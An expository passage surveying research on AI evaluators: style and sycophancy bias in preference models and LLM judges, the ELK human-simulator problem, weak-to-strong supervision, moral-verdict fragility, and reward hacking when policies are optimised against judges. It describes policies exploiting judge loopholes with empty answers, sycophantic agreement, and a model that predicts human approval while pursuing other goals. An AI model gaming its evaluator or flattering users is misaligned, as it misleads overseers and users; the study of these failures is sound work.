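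A weaker model gives style even more weight than people do. Suppose it sees style exactly but has only a noisy reading of quality, with error variance v. Style then helps it in two ways, as something people like and as a clue to the quality it cannot see. If ρ is the correlation between quality and style, the best weights are, apart from a common factor slightly below 1,

k = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + v)

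weight on the reading of quality = a × k

weight on style = b + a × ρ × (1 − k)

| Error variance v | Weight on quality reading | Weight on style | Style relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading at all | 0 | 0.90 | – |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The term a × ρ × (1 − k) represents the shortcut that should fade according to the argument from discernment. It does fade, but the term b remains. Someone who measured only the first few models in this series would see a steep fall and might expect it to continue to zero. In WorldPM, too, the correlation between the models' choices and length fell towards the correlation between the voters' own choices and length.

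Part of b may be reasonable, as when headings make an answer easier to use. The argument is about the rest, which people would reject if they could check the substance.

The argument applies most directly to preference models, because they are trained to predict human choices. It also implies that a cue's influence will level off at the strength it has for people. That doesn't fit the LLM judges of 2026, which mark answers down heavily for padding and invented citations. Unless people penalise these cues just as heavily, something besides human choices must have shaped those judges, such as deliberate training against known biases.

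### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening in the vault. People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell the right answer themselves.

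Two very different reporters could do well in this training. The first, called the direct translator, translates the predictor's information about the vault into terms people understand. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers as long as the video is accurate. If somebody replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

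An evaluator could learn to score how good an answer is, or it could learn to score how good a person would think the answer is, which makes it a human simulator. If the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat labelling mistakes as the easier part of the problem. They think careful labelling might reduce the error rate to about one in a billion, and that a training method that already favoured the direct translator would tolerate a few errors. They worry more that training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. They also look for any plausible case in which a method fails, so their argument doesn't show how likely the failure is.

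Preferences between answers are a much worse case than the vault. In the example above, the perfect predictor favours the worse answer in 9% of pairs, and that answer is always the more stylish one. The labels reward a model for learning this, so it needs no special tendency to imitate people. General remedies are also hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

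### Do models inherit a cue or amplify it?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on the same controlled pairs. They studied five cues: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each cue. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were mostly researchers' questions about language technology.

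A language model rewrote each answer to strengthen one cue. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for instance, physical activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". The model then rewrote that version back into plain language, and the study compared the two rewrites. Because the same model had written both, its general habits could not favour either. Three people judged each pair, and the study used the majority judgment.

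The evaluators were three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four preference models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. They preferred the version with the stronger cue in more than 60% of cases. The rate was 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. On average, the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed least about structure, which people also liked, and disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

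Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in a cue between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. People's choices leaned slightly against these cues, with an average correlation of −0.12, while a preference model's choices leaned clearly towards them, with an average of +0.36.

Part of the cause is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These pairs were not controlled, so the structured answers may also have been better in other ways. A model that fits such data will still learn that annotators tend to choose answers with structure and jargon.

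The high preference rates alone do not prove that models amplify what they learned. The two versions in a controlled pair differ in little except the cue. A preference model that had learned exactly the annotators' 65.5% lean, and no other difference between the versions, would score the structured one higher every time. A majority of three people with that same lean would prefer it only 73% of the time. The model would therefore look far more biased than the people, even though its b was the same as theirs.

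However, that can't explain why models and people prefer opposite things. If people prefer plain wording to jargon, a model that faithfully copied their preferences would too, so the models' preference for jargon and vagueness needs another explanation. One possibility is that models use technical vocabulary as a shortcut. It often accompanies real knowledge, so a model that can't assess the knowledge relies on the vocabulary. Another is that the two sets of labels came from different people. The annotators of the training data chose jargon slightly more often than not, and the paid online raters in the study may have had different tastes.

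If the shortcut amplifies human preferences, that amplification should fade as models get better at reading substance, but a taste inherited from annotators should persist even if other people don't share it. The study did not test which explanation is right, but one result counts against the shortcut simply fading with scale. The three LLM judges, which are much more capable than the small preference models, chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The preference models were much closer to people on this cue. Greater capability evidently did not bring the evaluators' taste for flattery into line with people's, though the comparison is loose because the LLM judges were trained differently.

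### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the best-studied error that models pick up from human preferences. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In Anthropic's released helpfulness data, agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and that selecting answers with a preference model sometimes made them less truthful.

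These results left open whether the preference models were at fault or the data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, separated the two mathematically. They assumed unlimited preference data and a preference model with unlimited capacity, so that none of the bias could come from a weak model. For a question that contains a false belief, they considered every pair of one answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. If p is the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, the labellers' bias is

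B = average of log(p / (1 − p)) over all such pairs

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal preference model provably gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when B is above zero. This theorem formalizes the inheritance argument. Using a larger model or more data does not change the sign of B, because B describes the labellers.

B can be negative even when people favour agreement more often than not. Suppose 60% of people prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The first nine contribute about 0.41 each and the tenth −4.60, so B, their average, is about −0.09, and the corrections get the higher average score. A few corrections that nearly everyone recognises as better can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement, which is mildly hopeful for anyone who collects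 preference data.

To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public preference models scored them all. On about 30–40% of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. These were ordinary preference models with limited ability, so some of the 30–40% may reflect factual errors that a larger model could avoid.

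This bias would also increase sycophancy less in a more capable policy if that policy rarely agreed with the mistake to begin with. The increase is proportional to p₁ × (1 − p₁), where p₁ is the share of the policy's answers that agree with the mistake before training. This product is 0.25 when half of the answers agree and about 0.01 when 1% do. But the paper also cites earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size, so greater knowledge does not reliably lower p₁.

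### Changing the labels

If the sensitivity comes from the labels, an obvious fix is to change the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with counterfactual training data. They took pairs from the original collection in which neither answer showed a given cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and trained the preference models to keep scoring the other answer higher. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

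Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon but only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models already liked structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy less, so the extra training left them liking both less than people do. This was likely because the added cue appeared only on rejected answers, so the best predictor of the new labels gives it a negative weight. Adding the cue to the chosen answer equally often would make it uninformative and push its weight towards zero. Either way, someone has to identify the cue first, so the method cannot remove a preference that nobody has noticed.

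Expert labels instead raise a, the weight on quality. Experts who give style the same weight as other people (b = 0.4) but quality twice the weight (a = 2) have a residual style weight of 0.2. With the same correlation between quality and style as before, a perfect predictor of their choices would favour the worse answer in about 5% of pairs instead of 9%. That is an improvement, but experts also have irrelevant preferences of their own, as shown by the reviewers who treated a Nobel laureate's manuscript more kindly.

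Labellers who wrote the question themselves may share the mistaken belief in it and so prefer an answer that agrees. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using labellers who did not write the questions would make preference models less sycophantic, but they did not test this. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving labellers an AI critic that points out how their judgement might be wrong, and leaving a case unlabelled if they are no longer confident. This would help much more when a labeller has overlooked an error than when they simply like the style.

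Checkable answers are a stronger remedy. If a program decides whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid, the label depends only on correctness, so b = 0. A weak evaluator would still use style as a clue, but the style weights in the table above would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, 0.13, 0.01 and finally zero as the evaluator became more capable. In this case the argument from discernment is right, and scale should remove the sensitivity. Shapira and colleagues make the related point that if a reward meant to track correctness favours wrong answers that agree with the user, the checker is badly specified.

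But people also want evaluators for essays and advice, which no program can label. Training on mathematics, where b has been removed from the labels, could teach an evaluator to check substance in general, or it could teach it to do so only in mathematics and rely on people's tastes elsewhere.

### Telling the evaluator to ignore style

An LLM judge can also be told to disregard style. This leaves the training data unchanged and relies on the model to separate quality from appeal when it judges. A more capable model should be better at this, so scale could make such instructions work better even if the underlying preference remains.

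The results so far are mixed. The newest LLM judges largely follow CALM's instruction to ignore the order of the answers, but typed decision models do not. Ji and colleagues' instructions for controlling style improved some judgements but also made scores more sensitive to harmless restyling.

The human simulator is a deeper problem for this reply. A prompt to "judge only whether the answer is correct" could lead a model to assess correctness, or to predict which answer a careful person would call correct. These judgments would differ only where careful people are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) suspected that prompting has a similar weakness, because showing a model a few examples encourages it to continue the text as people would. They thought fine-tuning was more likely to bring out the model's own knowledge.

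### Can a strong evaluator outgrow its labels?

The most ambitious reply is that a capable model might learn what its labellers were trying to judge and leave their mistakes behind. Burns and colleagues tested this with models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its imperfect verdicts to train a much larger one, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

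PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Here the student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct ones. If the weak supervisor scores 62%, the student 66% and the ceiling 70%, the PGR is 50%.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers over the supervisor's. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although all were trained to match its labels. This is direct evidence against the simplest form of the inheritance argument, in which more capable models always copy their supervisors more faithfully.

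Preference models did much worse. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's preference models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. Training the student first to predict the text of the answers, without their ratings, raised that share by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought it to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size, which helped with chess puzzles, did not help here. Burns and colleagues left open why preferences were so much harder.

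Even complete success on this test would not have removed b. The "correct" labels in the preference data were human choices, which reflected the weight people put on style. The ceiling was a model trained on those choices to predict them as well as it could. A PGR of 100% would mean that a student trained on a weak AI supervisor's labels predicted them equally well.

For style, it matters more which of its supervisor's mistakes a student can avoid copying, and the paper tested this in smaller experiments. When the wrong labels were random, the student could average them out and do much better than its supervisor. When the student could predict the mistakes perfectly, it hardly improved on the supervisor. When all the mistakes were on the longest inputs, students learned to copy them much faster than they copied a weak model's natural mistakes. In the most extreme test, the prompt included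 the weak label as somebody's opinion, and the average PGR was 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

A preference for long or well-formatted answers is closer to these predictable mistakes than to random ones, because it is systematic and even a simple program can detect the features behind it. Burns and colleagues also warn that their main results may be too optimistic, because large models learn from so much human text that people's errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors might not carry over to human labellers.

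*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found higher recovery on the training data but poor transfer to other data. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters supervised models with 8 billion. After ordinary weak-to-strong training on three sets of helpfulness preferences, the Llama students recovered 32%, 99% and 73% of the gap. These figures don't overturn the earlier 10%, because the supervisors were much closer in ability to their students than in the ChatGPT experiment. Recovery is also unstable when the gap is small, and one Qwen student reached 1,538%.

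Le and colleagues then tested the students on preference data from other sources, without further training. On average, ordinary students were 1.0 percentage point below the ceiling on data like their training data and 6.4 points below it on the other data. About 1.2 of those 6.4 points came from the weak labels, and the remaining 5.2 would have occurred even with the original labels. A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to what they were before this training removed most of the 1.2 points and none of the 5.2.

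We would expect roughly this result if each group of annotators had its own taste, because a model that learned one group's b exactly would mispredict another group's choices. The datasets also differ in their questions and the kinds of answers they compare, and the study did not separate these causes. But if preference models mainly learned to recognise quality, and quality were much the same across datasets, better labels on one dataset should have helped more on the others.

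Another result from Burns and colleagues suggests that a biased evaluator may still represent the information needed for better judgments. They trained a linear classifier on a large model's internal representations, using correct labels from several language tasks. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's internal representations. They relate this to earlier work in which biased training data produced biased outputs but left the intended concept clearly represented inside the model.

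An evaluator that learned b from people might likewise represent quality and style separately and combine them only in its final score. Developers could then do most of the training on the large, biased dataset and use a small, clean one to train a final score that uses only quality. Mathematics and programming can supply clean labels, but moral questions have no answer key, so their clean labels would have to come from people again.

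## Does the trend hold for ethical and harm judgements?

There is less evidence about moral verdicts than about mathematics or factual questions, and it is less encouraging. A larger model may give steadier verdicts when only the order of the options changes. But telling the same story from another point of view can still reverse a model's verdict, and having the model reason before it answers seems to help only a little.

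### Why these judgements are harder to test

Most of the trend data come from tasks with a known answer, where researchers can count an evaluator's mistakes. For a moral dilemma, they can usually only compare its verdict with people's verdicts. On subjective tests like these, WorldPM's models did not improve with more data. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that human ratings are themselves a doubtful standard. Following the social sciences, they call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. The original raters of one widely used set of summaries worked from a written definition of "fluency". Three later studies tested LLM judges on these summaries. In one, the judge received that definition with irrelevant additions, in another it received a new definition, and in the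 third it received none. "Harmful" and "unfair" leave much more room for interpretation than "fluent".

A feature that is a style cue in mathematics can be substance in ethics. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) describes a man who questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine often makes her anxious. When he ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her, three of four models blame nobody. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him instead. What he did about the tea is the same in both versions. But his refusal to consider that he might be at fault is arguably evidence about how he treats her, so calling the change an error requires a moral judgement.

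### How much safety counts in an overall verdict

An evaluator can detect that a response is unsafe and still base its verdict on other qualities. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), LLM judges compared models' answers on correctness, completeness, conciseness, style and safety, and also gave an overall verdict. Across four judges, the models' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. When the researchers altered the best-scoring model's answers, changing one important fact in each lowered the model's overall score by 13%, while rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

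The results don't prove that these judges, which date from 2023 and 2024, gave safety little weight. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety can't explain why one of them beat another. If the questions rarely invited a harmful answer, a judge that gave safety the most weight would have produced similar results. The comparison between sarcasm and error is also uneven, because the sarcastic rewrite changed the whole answer while the error affected only one claim.

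Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated how a judge compares two responses on particular qualities from how much each quality counts in its verdict. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. For each pair, a judge chose the better response and, in separate requests, indicated which one had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy, factual accuracy and harmfulness. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted each judge's choices:

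P(A preferred to B) = σ(c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dᵢ shows which response has more of attribute i, wᵢ is the weight of that attribute, and c is a constant. If A is kinder, B is more accurate, and nothing else differs, then d is +1 for empathy and −1 for accuracy. A judge with weights of 0.8 for empathy and 1.2 for accuracy chooses A 40% of the time. If the two weights are swapped, it chooses A 60% of the time, even though it still judges A to be kinder and B to be more accurate.

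When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Agreement was 91.5% for harmfulness but only 64.2% for factual accuracy. Even when two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Each judge weighted the attributes similarly in both halves of the data, but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

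Greater capability should make the attribute comparisons more accurate, but someone still has to decide how much empathy should count against correctness. Cao and colleagues raised average agreement with a chosen set of labels from 66.5% to 72.0% by adjusting the weights to fit those labels, but this method does not determine which labels to use.

The agreement on harmfulness is weaker evidence than it looks. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped, which leaves out many doubtful cases. Judges that agree may also share a mistake, and the study did not test whether rewording a response changes how harmful it seems. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that most automated harm judges barely reacted to added framing, while a few erred often. Instructing one of those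 few to grade only the content greatly reduced its errors.

### Telling the same story differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's example comes from a much larger test of 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe an everyday conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four models from 2024 and 2025 decided who was to blame. Some rewrites made a trivial edit, such as changing the weather. Others added a persuasive remark ("Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing") or retold the story from a different point of view. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all preserved the central conflict. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed and the percentage of original posts that received more than one verdict across three identical requests.

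| Model | Trivial edit | Persuasive remark | Point of view | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 9.8 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the trivial edits as harmless because, on average, they changed no more verdicts than repetition did. But the last column probably overstates the noise, because it counts a post if any of three runs differed, whereas the other columns compare a single new verdict with the majority of three. A like-for-like comparison might show a small effect from the trivial edits and a clear one from the persuasive remarks. GPT-4.1's verdicts changed the least on repetition but the most after a persuasive remark, so a consistent model is not necessarily hard to sway.

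Verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. Close cases are again the easiest to sway. Greater capability should make such cases rarer in mathematics, but some moral conflicts may stay close however capable the evaluator is, because the considerations on each side are nearly equal. Wording could keep deciding these conflicts if the evaluator must name a winner, but allowing it to report a near tie would avoid much of this problem.

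Two studies of newer models seem to contradict each other. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models ten dilemmas in two wordings each, and each model reached the same verdict under both wordings on at least nine of them. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a factory that may be leaking chemicals. They wrote each situation in five ways, at five levels of seriousness, and ran each version 100 times. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone could change how often the model took a particular action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change, 99 points, was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Madur also tested and found stable.

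The difference may come from the dilemmas. Many of Madur's are versions of textbook cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and the usual answers were probably in the models' training data. Libert and colleagues wrote new situations in which both options were defensible, and the 99 points are the worst case among many. Their study also concerns what a model does, not how it grades someone else's output. Still, an evaluator will often have to judge unfamiliar cases, so stability on famous ones is not very reassuring. Newer models were also not clearly more coherent. Libert and colleagues combined stability with three other measures into a score from 0 to 1, on which GPT-5.4 averaged 0.53 and the older Llama 3.3 averaged 0.68, though three situations are too few to rank the models.

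Turning reasoning on changed only 1% to 9% of the verdicts in Madur's study, though it made some models slightly more even-handed. Ten of the dilemmas came in three versions that differed only in a personal detail such as nationality or religion. DeepSeek-V3.1 treated the versions differently in three of the ten dilemmas without reasoning and in one with it, and two other models went from two such dilemmas to one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed about 19% of their verdicts, not much less than the 22% to 28% that ordinary models changed when the instructions were moved or the explanation had to come first.

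### Context that people also react to

Some changes in presentation affect people's judgements as well as models'. In one dilemma from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation spells out the deaths this could prevent, another adds the hostages' "terrified screams", and a third makes the hostages your own family. Across such dilemmas, these variations made nearly all of the 22 models more willing to break the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

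In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's judgements shifted by 8 points for consequences, 11 for emotional detail and 12 for family. Most models' judgements shifted the most for consequences. A model whose judgements matched people's on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did on the variations.

The screams do not change who lives or dies, so a perturbation test could count any reaction to them as bias. But an evaluator that never reacted would disagree with ordinary human judgement, and many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers. Whether an ideal evaluator would react at all depends on which moral view is right. The trend across generations gives no clear guidance either. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic reacted less than older ones, while newer models from Meta and DeepSeek reacted more. Letting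 the models reason made little difference.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

A more consistent evaluator may not have better judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. The small model changed its verdict with the order of the arguments, or called a tie, on 33.5% of the pairs, and the larger one on 10.7%. On the pairs that each model settled, they agreed with people about equally often (78.5% and 80.4%). The paper concludes that size mainly improves consistency, but this understates the larger model's advantage, because it also settled many pairs that the small one could not. If an unsettled pair counts as half right, the small model scores 69% and the larger one 77%.

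In the paper's training experiment, the small model wrote arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, judged them itself and learned from its own verdicts. Afterwards, swapping the options changed its choice in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. When it read the same conflict from each side, it sided with whoever was telling the story 44% of the time, about as often as before. It also became less steady as a judge of arguments, leaving 47.3% of the pairs unsettled. Of the features of wording that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured, the one it had favoured most when judging was the use of words such as "must" and "should", which make an argument sound firmer without improving its reasoning.

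Imposing consistency can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of 7 percentage points when researchers constrained models to reason within a consistent ethical framework. Good moral reasoning may require weighing consequences in one step and duties in the next.

### Knowing a norm and applying it

These failures bear on an older dispute about whether human values are too complex to specify. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the worry. Someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother far away from a burning building, and the machine blows up the building, hurling her out. The wish didn't specify that she should survive, and every simple fix leaves out something else.

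In a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this part of the problem much easier, because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person in most everyday cases. It would have objected to blowing up the building, for example. Since people can ask such a model questions and use its answers, they don't have to write human values down as a list of rules. Barnett did not claim that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to be ignorant of human values.

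Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI system to understand what people want. The difficulty was getting it to act on that understanding, since a system can predict human approval accurately while pursuing something else. Barnett answered that a usable specification differs from understanding inside a model, and that progress on specification should count for something. Both points can be right, since a good specification is valuable but does not by itself give another system the motive to follow it.

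Even if Barnett is right about everyday cases, style sensitivity remains a problem, because an evaluator may state a norm correctly and still misapply it when the presentation changes. For example, it might answer that a story's narrator deserves no more sympathy than anyone else in it, and then favor the narrator when judging a story. If developers use its verdicts as the specification, the specification will include the effects of wording as well as the norm, and asking the evaluator about the norm alone won't reveal this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely, and other work that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements. The closer match in larger models therefore doesn't guarantee that these gaps will close.

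Barnett could reply that people misapply their norms too, and that the comparison was with people. That reply is a good defence of the claim that machines can now provide ordinary human judgement, but it gives less support to the hope that far more capable evaluators will judge better than people do.

### What expert discernment would look like

An evaluator with expert ethical discernment should give the same verdict when only the wording changes, agree with people's reflective judgement, and give reasons that hold up when challenged. A test of rewording also needs cases where the verdict ought to change, because otherwise an evaluator that never changes its verdict would pass. Libert and colleagues included such cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a perfectly stable preference for openness that was wrong in the circumstances. It insisted on telling a customer the details of a data policy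 even after the legal team had warned that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

A reflective judgement is the one people reach after hearing each side and noticing where their own reactions conflict. Researchers could ask people to judge the same dilemma in several wordings, show them any contradictions and let them revise their answers. An evaluator that had only learned human preferences should predict the first answers better than the revised ones, while a more discerning evaluator should be closer to the revised ones. People would still disagree about some dilemmas however long they reflected, and the evaluator should then report that they are divided.

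Explanations from LLM judges often omit the cue that changed the verdict, so reading an evaluator's reasons isn't enough to test them. If an evaluator blames someone for breaking a promise, researchers could remove the promise from the story and check whether the evaluator still blames the person. They could also respond to the original verdict with a sound objection and, separately, with an equally confident bad one. Only the sound objection should change the verdict.

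## What happens when a policy is trained against the evaluator?

Benchmarks usually test an evaluator on outputs that weren't produced to score well with it. Training a policy against an evaluator searches for responses that score well. It finds good responses, but also ones the evaluator overrates. A bias that barely affects benchmark results can therefore have a large effect in training.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

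In the simplest kind of search, called best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is

score = q + w × s

where q is the quality of the response, s is its style and w = 0.2 is the residual style weight. Quality and style are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and style has a standard deviation of σ. The winner's expected quality is then

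expected quality = Mₙ / √(1 + w²σ²)

where Mₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 100 this is 2.51, which is what an unbiased evaluator would achieve.

If style varies as much as quality (σ = 1), the winner's expected quality is 2.46, so the bias does very little harm. If style can vary ten times as much, expected quality falls to 1.12 with the same evaluator, while the winner's average score rises from 2.56 to 5.61. The harm depends on w × σ, the weight on style multiplied by how far the policy can push it. An evaluator that put a quarter of the weight on style would do just as badly if the policy could push style four times as far.

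A fixed test could easily miss this. The evaluator picks the better of two responses 94% of the time when σ = 1, but only 65% when σ = 10. A benchmark made of ordinary responses would give a figure near 94%, even if the evaluator's accuracy is closer to 65% on the responses that training later produces.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar model, in which an LLM judge's score is the sum of true quality, a combined bias term and random noise. It counts training as reward hacking only when the bias term builds up while true quality stays flat or falls. The best-of-100 example doesn't meet that definition, because the winner is still better than an average response, though by less than its score suggests.

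### Which errors a policy finds

A policy can also exploit errors that are too rare to look like a bias. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that earns top marks from the evaluator. On a test of 1,000 responses, the flaw would affect about one score. But if the evaluator picked the best of 100 responses, it would choose a flawed one about 10% of the time, and if it picked from 1,000, about 63% of the time.

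In reinforcement learning, the policy then learns from the response and produces more like it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with LLM judges as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 known types of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each type they calculated the exposure before training:

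exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the policy's responses that have the flaw, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first flaw sooner.

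The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three of its runs on hard problems and the other in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted certain empty answers much more often.

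Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Training adjusts each response's score relative to the other responses in its group, so a response gains most when the others fail. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response's adjusted score is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. An empty answer that fools the judge therefore gets the highest adjusted score on problems the policy can't solve honestly.

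These results do not show that small policies readily find such flaws by themselves. A judge can reward a flaw only if the policy produces it, and only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the flaws by first fine-tuning the policy on examples. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

### The first scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure how this effect grows. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

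They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero at the start and grows as the policy's outputs become less like those of the original policy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in the gold-standard score, then

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how much it hurts later. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 100 responses gives a gain of 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses and falls back to 1.16 with 60,000, even though the score from the smaller model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

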